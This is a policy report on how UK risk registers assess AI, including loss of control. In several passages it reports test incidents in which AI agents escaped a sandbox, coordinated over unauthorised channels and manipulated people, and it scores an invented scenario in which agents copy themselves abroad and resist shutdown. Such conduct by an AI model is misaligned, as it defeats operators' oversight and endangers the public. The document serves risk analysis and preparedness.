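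In February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister, Dan Jarvis, did not commit to that but said the AI Risk Register already included them. He said this register covered "the full spectrum of AI risks", including defence, which Clark and Vallance had not listed.

The government does not appear to have published any part of the register by December 2026. It is no longer clear who owns the register, because the prime minister broke up DSIT in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists AI strategy and the AI Security Institute among the responsibilities moving to the Cabinet Office, but does not mention the Central AI Risk Function. Guidance issued in September still described the team as DSIT's.

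Ministers have not published the register's scoring scale, its time horizon, the number of entries or the wording of any scenario. Clark said the register helped the government to track risks and "reduce their impact and likelihood", which suggests that officials judge both, although people often talk about risk this way without scoring anything.

The AI Security Institute has planned a similar product of its own. In an undated job advert, *AI Risk Analysis Lead*, it sought someone to lead up to three analysts and design a quarterly report on emerging AI risks, including their "impact and likelihood". The advert does not explain how this report would relate to the register.

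The UK government has published one numerical scale for AI risks, in its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), but the toolkit is for public bodies that build or buy AI systems. Project teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, as in the NSRA, though the likelihood bands are very different.

| Estimated chance | Score on the national matrix | Score in the AI project toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | 1 |
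| 4% | 3 | 1 |
| 10% | 4 | 2 |
| 30% | 5 | 3 |

Teams then multiply the two scores, so a 4% chance of catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5, the same as a negligible problem that is almost certain to happen. This would be a poor way to rank national emergencies, though it may be tolerable for a chatbot project. There is no evidence that the AI Risk Register uses this scale, but the example shows that readers can't interpret a score like "likelihood 3" without seeing the probability bands.

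### The effects of separation and secrecy

There are good reasons to assess AI separately. Officials do not have to decide whether AI is an acute or chronic risk, they can record scenarios that might not meet the NSRA's evidence requirements, and they can spend more time on causes. The Central AI Risk Function has been preparing common AI scenarios and mapping what leads to them, so that teams can address the causes. The national register is weaker on causes because planning for common consequences helps mainly with the response.

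Some secrecy is also reasonable. A detailed scenario for an AI-assisted attack could show an attacker where the country's defences are weak, and officials may be franker about low-quality evidence when they know the assessment will stay private. But the NSRA is at least as sensitive, and the government still publishes a version of it.

Researchers have also shown that a public assessment of AI is possible. In Australia, 64 experts in AI and governance used the UK's national risk method to assess five national-scale AI threats, including people relying on unreliable AI agents. They concluded that existing safeguards were inadequate, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025).

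Readers cannot compare AI with other risks, which is the main problem with keeping it in a separate register. For example, they can find a long power cut on the national matrix but have no comparable rating for a rogue AI system. Officials with access to both registers may have the same difficulty if the two use different bands or time horizons. The 2026 reorganisation could make this easier to fix, because the Cabinet Office, which runs the NSRA, has now taken over AI strategy.

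Secrecy also means that outside experts cannot correct mistakes. The weaknesses of the 2023 assessment are visible because the government published it, but nobody outside government can tell whether the register's loss-of-control scenarios are any more precise. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the government's risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate, Narayan, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed to the AI Security Institute's work. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety, the first of which was the lack of defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. MPs could debate a threshold more easily if the government published the register and they could see the current estimates, though publication would not settle what level of risk is acceptable.

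Keeping the scenarios unpublished also affects organisations that might have to deal with an AI emergency. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, warning that a major one could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. It also said it would explore stronger protection for hospitals and utilities against AI-related risks, including loss of control. Jarvis had confirmed more than seven months earlier that the register contained such scenarios. Officials may have used them to plan the new work, but hospitals and utilities had no published version from which to start their own planning.

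## The 2025 Chronic Risks Analysis: AI assessed without probabilities

When the UK government took chronic risks off the national matrix, it promised to assess them differently. It published the resulting Chronic Risks Analysis in July 2025, with four pages on AI and no scores. By then a public inquiry had found serious faults in how officials chose and scored scenarios, which strengthened the case for a different method.

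### The Covid-19 Inquiry and the single scenario

In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* set out five major flaws in how the UK had assessed risk before the pandemic. The first was relying too much on a single scenario, a problem the Lords committee had also heard about. Officials had paired pandemic influenza with a much smaller outbreak of a new disease, as in the 2017 register.

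| Year of assessment | Deaths, pandemic influenza | Deaths, emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

In 2019 one of the two death tolls was 4,100 times the other. Officials had no scenario for a new disease that spread as widely as influenza. The Inquiry rejected the defence that nobody could have foreseen one, because two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already caused outbreaks.

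The smaller figure came from SARS. The health department's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had advised that an outbreak of a new respiratory disease was probable, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact more precisely. The assessment still required a number, and the department based its scenario on SARS alone. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry called this a significant error, because it led planners to expect that a new disease would not spread far enough to cause a pandemic. A department that had to score AI could make the same mistake by borrowing figures from the nearest past event, such as a large cyber attack.

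Three of the other flaws also matter for AI. Officials planned to cope with the effects of a pandemic and gave little thought to stopping its spread. They mostly assessed emergencies one at a time, so they missed how one could set off others and how the response could do damage. A government board later noted that lockdown partly explained a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, and that the risk assessments had not fully covered such measures. Officials also neglected long-term problems such as poor public health, which left many people more vulnerable to the pandemic.

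The Inquiry agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering that likelihood should count for less when governments set priorities. It also wanted more scenarios, up to and beyond the reasonable worst case. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that her team did not realistically have the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. Three scenarios for each of the 89 risks in the 2023 register would mean 267 assessments, each needing evidence and expert review. But officials could reserve the extra work for risks where a single scenario is most likely to mislead, and AI would be a strong candidate.

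The third recommendation in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* was that the UK's governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range. The UK government had already added more general disease scenarios to the 2022 NSRA, which the Inquiry welcomed but considered unfinished. The government responded formally to the Inquiry in January 2025, and in a later update it listed a new edition of the register and the Chronic Risks Analysis among the publications that it said showed its determination to build resilience.

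The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) came out in the same month as the formal response. It was the first edition to draw on a "dynamic" NSRA, in which officials reassess risks more regularly. This partly met the Lords committee's earlier complaint that assessments were outdated. But AI was still not on the matrix, so it had no score to update.

### How the analysis works

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 risks in seven themes, from terrorism to plant pests. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed its method. They argued that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks made "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective".

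This argument is convincing for antimicrobial resistance, which is already killing people, so the useful question is how many more will die. It is less convincing for some of the dangers that officials classify under AI. For example, a biological attack planned with AI's help either happens within two years or doesn't, and the NSRA already has a method for scoring attacks.

Officials first gathered published evidence on each risk and asked academics and other departments to challenge it. They then considered how the risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or, where there were none, holding workshops. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. The write-ups all use the same headings, including current evidence, vulnerabilities, mitigations and possible futures. There are only 25 because the government was still reviewing its analysis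 of end-to-end encryption.

The government suggests that organisations write their own short scenarios combining several chronic risks, and follow one of them from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond. In its worked example, criminals use AI-designed ransomware to launch more and worse attacks, companies try to hire more security staff, and many fail because too few people have the skills. This two-sentence example is the closest the analysis comes to a full AI scenario. The Inquiry had asked for several scenarios in place of one, but the government published none of its own for AI.

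The advice for these workshops is also slightly contradictory. Facilitators should begin with an exercise in which nobody rejects an idea as too improbable, but if the discussion becomes very utopian or dystopian, they should steer it back by asking about the upside or downside. That is sensible for a company planning its next decade, but in a discussion of AI it could lead people to drop the catastrophic outcomes that a reasonable worst-case scenario is meant to capture.

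The analysis also dates quickly. Pat McFadden, the minister who introduced it, called it "a snapshot in time" and planned a new analysis before the end of the Parliament, which could last until 2029. The public assessment of AI might therefore go unchanged for four years, while the government reassessed floods and power cuts continuously.

### The AI entry

Officials focused on frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that can do a wide range of tasks. They were concerned that AI could advance faster than safety measures, that people could misuse it, and that it could disrupt society and the economy.

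The 2025 Chronic Risks Analysis summarised the evidence on AI in about a page, covering biased decisions, data poisoning (in which attackers corrupt the data a model learns from), fraud, child sexual abuse material, lost jobs and energy use. It gave examples of what AI systems could do, such as passing exams and making images from text, and cited a government paper from 2023.

The entry's only statistic is that the computing power used to train AI models was "currently doubling every 3-4 months". The UK Government took this figure from a 2023 review, which could not show the rate in 2025. Small errors in a doubling time also quickly become large errors in projected computing power.

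| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 times | about 1 million times |
| 4 months | 8 times | about 33,000 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | about 1,000 times |

Over the register's five-year horizon, computing power that doubles every three months would end up about a thousand times greater than if it doubled every six. An assessor would face that uncertainty before considering what harm the extra computing power could do.

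The entry's examples of vulnerable people are groups already harmed by biased data, workers with repetitive jobs in fields such as finance, and potential victims of cyber attacks. Officials listed the AI Security Institute, a health service AI laboratory and a new AI security research programme as mitigations. The entry includes none of the Institute's test results.

Officials then divided possible futures into "short-term trajectories" and "longer-term uncertainties", without saying when one ended and the other began. In the short term, they thought AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust, especially among people who had lost jobs, and open-source models could help less sophisticated attackers. The longer-term uncertainties were the effect on employment and a possible AI arms race between countries. But their source for the arms race was a 2024 government announcement about staying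 ahead in the "new AI arms race", so ministers had already described it as under way.

Nearly all the statements about harm use "could", "may" or "might". The only prediction about AI that the entry calls "likely" is of huge gains in productivity. In the separate entry on cyber security, officials quoted a firmer warning, a 2024 judgement by the National Cyber Security Centre that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. That phrase is on the probability yardstick, so officials were willing to publish a probability about AI when another agency had already produced one.

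The entry ends with a diagram that links AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic, including organised crime and disinformation. The two acute risks are cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The note on the CBRN link reads "Frontier AI may be used to design bioweapons". Other entries add some detail, such as the one on engineering biology, for which officials considered AI tools that could help create new pathogens and toxins.

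All these security risks involve people using AI to do harm or tampering with it. The analysis does not mention loss of control, autonomous AI agents or tests for dangerous capabilities. Its remark about AI outpacing safety measures comes closest. A company using the analysis to plan for AI would have found nothing in it about an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which came about a year later.

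It is unclear why officials left out loss of control. They may have thought it too speculative or kept it for the unpublished AI Risk Register. The method did not require them to omit it, since a short paragraph on it would have needed no probability and would have fitted easily under "longer-term uncertainties".

### Directions without sizes

A written analysis can show some things that a matrix hides, most clearly whether a risk is rising or falling. Suppose AI tripled the chance of a biological attack in the next two years, from 0.3% to 0.9%. The likelihood score on the national matrix would stay at 2, because both figures fall in the same band. A reader of the Chronic Risks Analysis would at least learn that AI may be making such attacks more likely, but its diagram would look the same if AI had raised the chance from 0.3% to only 0.301%.

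The analysis also covers interactions between risks, which the Inquiry had found missing from the NSRA. Officials ranked the risks by counting the links between them. Weak international institutions directly affect the largest number of other risks, and threats from foreign states have the most links overall, 11 of them to acute risks. Officials did not name AI among the highest or lowest risks in these rankings.

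The counts are hard to interpret because strong and weak links count equally, and because the government published only part of the full map. Nine other entries, including those on terrorism and plant pests, show AI as an example of a connected risk, but AI's own diagram shows only two of the nine. The diagrams need not match, because the government presents these links as examples, but a reader who looks only at AI's entry could easily underestimate how many other risks it is connected to.

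In principle, a written analysis can also set out disagreements that a matrix would hide inside a score. The advice for workshops is to record different perspectives and to "resist allowing one particular value set to dominate". Officials did describe opposing possibilities for jobs, writing that AI might cause unemployment or might open up some roles by lowering the skill they require. But they left out the dispute over present and future harms that Janjeva and colleagues described, although the Chronic Risks Analysis had room for it.

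The main drawback of this approach is that readers can't compare how serious the risks are. AI gets four pages, the same as plant pests and one fewer than foodborne diseases, but the length reflects a standard layout, and nothing else indicates which of the three could do the most damage.

The analysis also sets no thresholds, so no change in AI would oblige anyone to act. In *Climate Change*, a written answer to Parliament, Jarvis (2025) said policy makers were "encouraged to consider" how chronic risks might affect their areas and interact with acute risks. A department responsible for a cyber attack scenario could therefore read that AI was making attacks more sophisticated and leave the score and plan unchanged.

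Scores do not guarantee action, though. From 2008 to 2019 the government's risk assessments repeatedly included an assurance that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan, did not receive it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. Even so, the assurance was specific enough for the Inquiry to check. The AI entry contains no comparable assurance about preparedness, so an inquiry after an AI emergency would have much less to hold officials to.

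### Climate change and tipping points

Like AI, climate change has no place on the matrix, and its worst effects may be decades away. Officials used the same headings for both risks but were far more specific about climate change.

| | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trend so far | About 1.3°C of warming since pre-industrial times | Training compute doubling every 3–4 months |
| People or property at risk in the UK | 5.5 million homes and businesses at risk of flooding | No figure |
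| Dated forecast | 1.5°C of warming likely in the early 2030s unless emissions fall rapidly | None |
| Longer-term possibilities | Disrupted ports, overheated data centres, greener cities | Job losses, new kinds of work, an arms race |

The treatment of climate and AI differs most in the first three rows. For the longer term, officials described both by listing a few things that "could" happen, without giving ranges. This suggests that some of the vagueness about AI comes from the format.

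Other entries show that officials could have been more precise without using probabilities. The entry on critical minerals cites three International Energy Agency projections of demand for minerals used in clean energy. Demand doubles between 2023 and 2030 under 2023 policies, almost triples by 2030 if governments keep their announced pledges, and quadruples by 2040 if the world is on course for net zero emissions. The entry on international institutions gives similar projections for warming, which could peak at 2.6–3.1°C if countries fully carry out their national climate plans, and would peak lower if they also kept their strictest net-zero pledges.

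Each of these numbers depends on a stated condition, and nobody has to say how probable the condition is. Officials could have treated AI the same way, by describing the cyber attacks they would expect if models kept improving at the current rate and those they would expect if progress stalled. The results would be less reliable than climate projections, because scientists have tested models that link emissions to warming, and AI has no agreed equivalent. But a department could at least prepare for each case and watch which one was developing.

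Sudden change is harder to fit into either document. A climate tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system shifts abruptly or irreversibly. In a parliamentary question in September 2025, the Cabinet Office was asked what it had done to consider tipping points when it updated the register that January. Jarvis replied that officials considered how longer-term trends might change the acute risks in the register, and he pointed to the Chronic Risks Analysis. Tipping points appear in neither his reply nor the analysis's climate entry.

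In the analysis's entry on pollution, the UK Government did describe a tipping point, at which a gradual build-up of pollutants causes a significant change, with knock-on effects on fresh water and biodiversity. It could have written a similar passage about the climate, and about AI, where steady improvement might at some point produce a system that people cannot control.

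## The 2026 UK register and the dispute over loss of control

AI is still a chronic risk in the National Risk Register of July 2026 and is still not on the matrix. The main change is an instruction to the departments that own the acute risks. In 2025, ministers encouraged policy makers to consider how chronic risks might affect their areas. The UK government now writes in its guide to the register that risk owners "must also evidence" how chronic risks such as AI appear in acute events and make them worse. They must do this whenever officials update the NSRA or the register.

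In the guide, officials give one example of AI's effect, which is that it can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and allowing less skilled attackers to carry them out. Digital risks also make up much of what is new in this edition. Defence Online (2026) counted seven added risks, including a range of cyber threats. Darren Jones, the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, told Parliament that AI gave criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks.

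AI therefore enters the register through its effects on other risks. The government could have given this answer to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in 2023. This approach suits harms that people cause with AI's help, because responders are already familiar with the kind of emergency that results. But it only works if the other entries are revised in response to evidence about AI.

### From evidence to a score

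The register has a new entry on a cyber attack against water infrastructure. In the scenario, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, an attacker gets into the systems that run a water company's equipment and releases destructive malware. The company can no longer see or control what its equipment is doing. A large population loses water and sewage services, and recovery could take several months.

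The owner of this risk has to judge the attackers' intent, their capability and the company's vulnerability. AI raises capability if it can carry out more of the attack. It could raise or lower vulnerability, because defenders can also use it to find weaknesses. Jarvis, as security minister, said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found critical flaws that people and automatic tools had missed for over two decades, according to Computer Weekly. A water company can fix such a flaw if it finds it before attackers do. The owner might also have to rewrite the scenario, which describes an attack on one company, because cheap automation could let the same attackers hit several at once.

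Even strong evidence might not change the score. In an invented example, four groups can carry out the attack, and each has a 2% chance of doing so within two years. If the groups act independently, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%, which scores 4. If AI raises the number of capable groups to 14, the chance rises to just under 25%, but the score is still 4.

The published scores may also be too coarse to show the effect on a single target. The new entries for attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems all have a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, probably because these very different targets were scored as a group. The Record reported that in 2023 officials gave cyber attacks on all infrastructure sectors one combined impact rating of "moderate", although they rated a total failure of the electricity transmission system as "catastrophic".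 The matrix in the 2026 guide has 73 labels for 95 risks and uses a single label for "a wide variety of cyber attacks". If that label still marks an average, new evidence about how AI affects attacks on water companies would barely change its position.

In the guide, officials do not attribute any change of score to AI. The only increase they explain is in the impact of a water infrastructure failure, which rose to 5 after they found that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had thought. Cyber attacks on infrastructure are still scored as having a moderate impact, as they were in 2023, and the three new scenarios have no earlier likelihood scores to compare. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence body, handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, double the previous number. Nearly all of those were much milder than the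 register's scenarios, so the doubling does not mean that the scenarios are twice as likely. However, risk owners now have to explain how they interpret such evidence.

AI minister Kanishka Narayan has described the danger in stronger terms than the matrix does. Ingham (2026) reported his view in October in *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable*. A 5–25% chance in two years is far from inevitable, but both statements can be true over a longer period. If the two-year chance stays at 15%, the chance of at least one attack in 20 years is about 80%. At 5%, it is only 40%. Narayan's claim therefore fits the upper part of the band, unless he meant a less severe attack or expected the danger to grow.

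A case in November fitted the government's approach well because the emergency was a cyber attack and AI was part of how it happened. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack on the work and pensions ministry, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The approach works less well when the AI system itself is the problem. Owners have to consider chronic risks "as set out in the Chronic Risks Analysis", but its AI entry, which dates from July 2025, leaves out autonomous agents and loss of control. An owner could therefore follow the guide in full without considering an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes.

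### The range in the digital outage entry

The 2026 register did not exclude risks just because they were uncertain. Officials plotted the new entry for "digital resilience failure", a CrowdStrike-style outage, at 5–25% likelihood and "significant" impact, in the same square as heavy snow. But its uncertainty lines run from 1% to above 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact.

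Those ranges cover very different expected losses. If cost alone set the impact score, a moderate outage would cost at least £100 million and a catastrophic one at least £10 billion. The expected loss could then be £1 million (a 1% chance of losing £100 million) or £2.5 billion (a 25% chance of losing £10 billion), which is 2,500 times as much. Anyone who says that AI is too uncertain for the register has to explain why a range this wide was acceptable for software failures.

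One explanation is that a mass outage had already happened, so officials knew how a faulty update could spread and which services it could stop, even though they did not know how bad the next one would be. For a large loss-of-control incident, they would have to imagine how it could happen as well as how bad it would be.

The uncertainty lines also don't show which likelihoods go with which impacts, and this matters a great deal for AI. They extend from one dot along each axis, so they give only a range of likelihoods and a range of impacts. The lines would look the same whether mild outages were likely and catastrophic ones very unlikely, or officials were equally unsure about both. AI agents have already caused several small incidents and no national disaster, and a dot in the middle of the grid would describe neither kind of event. Officials could write two linked scenarios instead, one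 limited and one severe. The 2026 register has eight linked scenarios for other risks.

### The argument in Parliament

On 20 February 2026 the Cabinet Office received the parliamentary question about putting loss of control in the next register. Jarvis replied that the government reviewed all the register's risks to make sure it had the best scenarios for emergency preparation. He also referred to the Chronic Risks Analysis and the AI Risk Register, neither of which gives planners a public scenario for loss of control.

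The science department received a question on the same day about how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. In his answer, Narayan described the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow human goals. Such research may prevent an emergency, but he did not name a coordinating body, a response plan or an exercise to prepare for one.

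A House of Lords Library briefing, written for a debate that January, helps to explain the caution. It distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising AI systems properly, from active loss of control, in which the systems undermine human control. Passive loss could occur because AI decisions are too fast or obscure to check, or because competition pushes organisations to automate too much. Active loss could occur by design or because a system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

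The briefing reports that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a significant risk. The effects would depend on what the system had the power to do and what it was trying to achieve. The likelihood, nature and timing of an incident were all highly uncertain, which is close to what Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel define as deep uncertainty.

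The government had nevertheless already commissioned RAND, a US-based research organisation, to study how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents. RAND published its report in July 2025, the same month as the Chronic Risks Analysis. It recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that developers establish procedures for escalating and containing an incident.

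The evidence changed considerably in the summer of 2026. In his September statement to MPs, Narayan described incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. In one, an AI agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated through an unauthorised channel over several days. Some agents tried to get real people to do things the agents' operators had not intended.

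Narayan also gave reasons not to draw strong conclusions from these cases. They all arose in testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some of the agents had been told they were in a simulation, and kept operating on that assumption after reaching the real internet. He said existing best practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. But he also said the organisations affected had met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions. If both statements are right, meeting the required standards is not enough to protect an organisation against such agents.

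MPs have mostly responded by asking for new laws. Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether reporting requirements were adequate and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. The ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed in November include the absence of mandatory incident reporting and of powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment, but not the lack of a register entry.

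### The case for an acute entry

CLTR has argued for planning and rehearsing for AI emergencies, in a report summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon. It wants the government to test the national response regularly, with leading AI companies taking part. It also wants companies to report serious incidents, and ministers to have emergency powers to obtain information, direct a company's actions and restrict access to its models.

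Most of this requires legislation, which Parliament could pass without changing the register. An entry for loss of control would still help hold someone responsible for the risk, because whoever led on it would have to write a scenario, defend it before experts and revise it at each update. Ministers could appoint a lead without an entry, and the obvious choice is the Cabinet Office, which is now in charge of AI strategy.

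It would also make exercises easier. A hospital and a power company could rehearse the same published scenario, for example by practising how to work without any system a rogue agent might have reached. Opponents could reply that a local resilience forum can do no more about an agent running in a foreign data centre than about organised crime. Local responders could do little to stop the agent, but they would still have to deal with the damage.

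The best argument for an entry is that part of the response would be different. Restoring a water company's systems would not end the emergency if an agent still had access to them, perhaps through several copies running elsewhere. Someone would have to find the copies, cut off their access and get whoever runs them to shut them down. The NCSC has told organisations to keep an emergency shutdown capability for their own agents, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* (2026). A national plan would also have to cover agents that belong to somebody else.

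Security teams already do similar work when they remove human hackers from a network. Unlike with human hackers, the quickest remedy for an AI agent may be to call the company that runs the model and have the agent switched off, provided that officials know whom to call and can require the company to act. Planners would discover in their first exercise that officials lack this power.

### The case against

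The government's main counterargument is common-consequence planning. The 2026 guide repeats that the UK prepares for the effects many risks share, "regardless of their cause". The agents that attacked Hugging Face caused a cyber incident, and the register includes many cyber incidents. The earlier NSRA's test for new scenarios also made it harder to add near-duplicates of existing entries.

That test poses a problem for supporters of an entry. There is good evidence for limited incidents, such as an agent breaking into one company, but they look like an existing cyber entry. A catastrophic and permanent loss of human control over powerful AI systems would be unlike anything on the list, but it has no precedent. An entry would have to describe something in between, such as many agents disrupting several essential services at once and continuing to spread while responders tried to stop them.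 This would be faster and broader than the existing cyber scenarios, and the summer's incidents offer some evidence for each part of it.

The second objection is that nobody agrees on the scenario. "Loss of control" covers both a gradual decline in human oversight and a sudden break-out. A single entry could not describe both, but the register could use two. In 2026 officials added an acute entry for interference in the democratic process (Cabinet Office, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, 2026). The entry includes "deterioration of the online information space", although disinformation already had an entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis. Similarly, passive loss of control could remain a chronic risk while active loss of control became an acute one.

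Officials also plan for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, which the World Health Organization calls "disease X". Because they do not know what the pathogen will be, they plan for an assumed scenario in which it infects up to half the population. The comparison with loss of control is limited, because history gives a rough rate for pandemics but not for loss of control. It still shows that planners can work with an assumed scenario when they cannot describe the cause.

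The strongest objection to a severe scenario is that the evidence for it is weak. A guessed likelihood would appear beside flood scores based on long records, and readers might trust both equally. To address this, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed in 2023 that officials assess vulnerability as well as likelihood for the register's acute risks. They would examine how well existing safeguards worked, what crisis plans existed and how fast a risk could develop. Assessors could do much of this for AI now. The AI Security Institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. This is useful evidence about vulnerability, although it doesn't provide a probability.

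For a limited incident, the evidence objection is now much weaker than when the Lords Library published its briefing. After the summer of 2026, it would be hard to argue that the chance of an AI agent escaping its operators' control and damaging a British organisation in the next year was below 1 in 100,000, the threshold in the earlier NSRA. It is much less clear whether the damage would amount to a national emergency, and the score would depend heavily on how officials wrote the scenario.

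AI campaigners are not the only people asking for a new entry in the register. *Calling for changes to the national risk register* (Berry, 2026) includes a request from four MPs to add risks from the UK's lack of digital sovereignty, meaning its lack of control over the technology it relies on. If every such campaign succeeded, the register would become longer and harder for planners to use. That is a reason to apply the entry test strictly to AI. The middle scenario has a reasonable chance of passing it.

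### Planning for incidents with AI agents

The government began planning for AI emergencies without waiting for a register entry. In September Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He did not say how the money would be divided.

The Cabinet Office said in its October announcement that the NCSC and the AI Security Institute were involved in work on responding to such incidents, which would require new expertise and capabilities. Officials would also consider how organisations could identify and report near misses, and whether to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to address loss of control and other AI risks.

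Near-miss reporting could be especially useful to the register because AI has had too few serious accidents for anyone to estimate a rate from those alone. Aviation authorities learn from dangerous events that stop short of a crash. For AI, a count of attempted escapes, with a record of what stopped each one, would give assessors a starting point for an estimate. They would still need to know how many agents were running and how many incidents went unreported.

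The October announcement is hard to reconcile with the register's classification. In the guide, chronic risks "gradually erode" the country's strengths over many years, but the Cabinet Office is preparing for sudden emergencies. Narayan's speech on the day of the announcement, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), said that people were already crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence", which also seems to describe a faster change than gradual erosion.

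The government can defend this by saying that AI as a whole is a chronic risk and that particular AI incidents are acute risks. It treats climate change that way, with floods and heatwaves on the matrix and the warming that worsens them in the Chronic Risks Analysis. But while the matrix includes cyber attacks that AI can make worse, it includes no incident that an AI agent starts by itself. Officials could add one before the next full edition, since the UK government (2026) said in a report on its Resilience Action Plan that it updates its risk assessments "dynamically". By early December 2026 it had not announced any such addition.

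## Putting an AI loss-of-control scenario through the UK scoring rules

The UK government has published enough of its method for an outsider to try scoring a loss-of-control incident. The scenario and probabilities below are invented to show how the scoring rules work, and are not estimates of what AI will do.

A British software company runs AI agents that maintain its customers' computer systems, including those of hospitals and power networks. The agents bypass their access limits, copy themselves to rented servers abroad and interfere with attempts to shut them down. Power, hospital and payment systems fail on and off for three weeks. About 2,000 people die, and the damage costs £20 billion.

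### Malicious act or accident?

The risk's owner first has to decide whether this is a malicious risk, judged over two years, or a non-malicious one, judged over five. Nobody at the company intended harm, but the agents behave much like human intruders. Sir Ken McCallum of MI5 described this difficulty in an October 2025 speech quoted by the House of Lords Library, saying that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but could still cause it.

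People can also deliberately make systems hard to control. The Library's briefing gives two possible motives: harming others and protecting a system from interference. Someone with the second motive might not be malicious.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted six kinds of catastrophe by intent and other features. Chin classed cyber attacks as intentional, a gradual loss of control as unintentional, and a sudden loss of control as "variable". An AI system that is competent enough can carry out a harmful plan whether or not it intends anything.

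The choice also determines how the owner estimates likelihood. If the scenario is classed as an attack, the agents have plenty of capability but perhaps no intent, and the published method does not explain how to convert that into a percentage. If it is classed as an accident, the owner needs data, and there is very little.

Officials have already dealt with a similar problem for banks. HM Government's 2023 register has separate entries for a cyber attack on a retail bank and a technological failure at one. They could likewise write one entry for agents that somebody releases deliberately and another for agents that escape by themselves. A case where a criminal's agent goes far beyond its instructions would still fit neither entry well.

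### A hazard that grows

Suppose the expected number of such incidents per year (the hazard) starts at 0.001 and doubles every year as agents become more capable and more common. The chance of at least one incident over a period is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of the yearly hazards. *H* is 0.003 over two years (0.001 + 0.002), 0.031 over five years, and 1.023 over ten.

The table compares this with a steady hazard of 0.0015 a year, which gives the same result over two years. The last row applies the usual bands to ten years, although the UK does not assess risks over that period.

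| Period | Steady hazard | Score | Doubling hazard | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.3% | 2 | 0.3% | 2 |
| 5 years | 0.7% | 2 | 3% | 3 |
| 10 years | 1.5% | 3 | 64% | 5 |

If the owner calls the risk malicious, the two futures get the same score, although one is about 40 times as dangerous as the other over ten years. If the owner calls it an accident, the scores differ by one point.

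Regular reassessment would raise the score as the danger grew, but a longer horizon would raise it sooner. With a two-year horizon, the doubling hazard first scores 4 at the start of year six and 5 at the start of year eight. With a five-year horizon, it reaches 4 at the start of year two and 5 at the start of year five. The extra three or four years matter to a power company that needs a long time to replace its control systems.

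This all assumes that assessors know the hazard is doubling, which they could not learn by waiting for incidents. Five years without an incident would be 97% likely if the hazard doubled and 99% likely if it stayed level, so they would learn almost nothing from a quiet period. They would need other evidence, such as near-miss reports or tests of what agents can do.

The ten-year figure also depends heavily on the assumption that the hazard keeps growing. If better safeguards stopped that growth after year five, the ten-year chance would be about 10% instead of 64%. This supports the Cabinet Office's view that long horizons add a lot of uncertainty. But a register could publish both figures with the assumption behind each, and planners would learn more from them than from a two-year score of 2.

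### Experts in two camps

Suppose the government asks a panel of specialists for the chance of loss of control within five years. Half say 0.1%, which scores 1, and half say 30%, which scores 5. The published method includes no rule for combining conflicting estimates. The risk's owner could use the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product.

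| The two estimates | Arithmetic mean | Score | Geometric mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 30% | 15% | 4 | 1.7% | 3 |
| 0.0001% and 30% | 15% | 4 | 0.05% | 1 |
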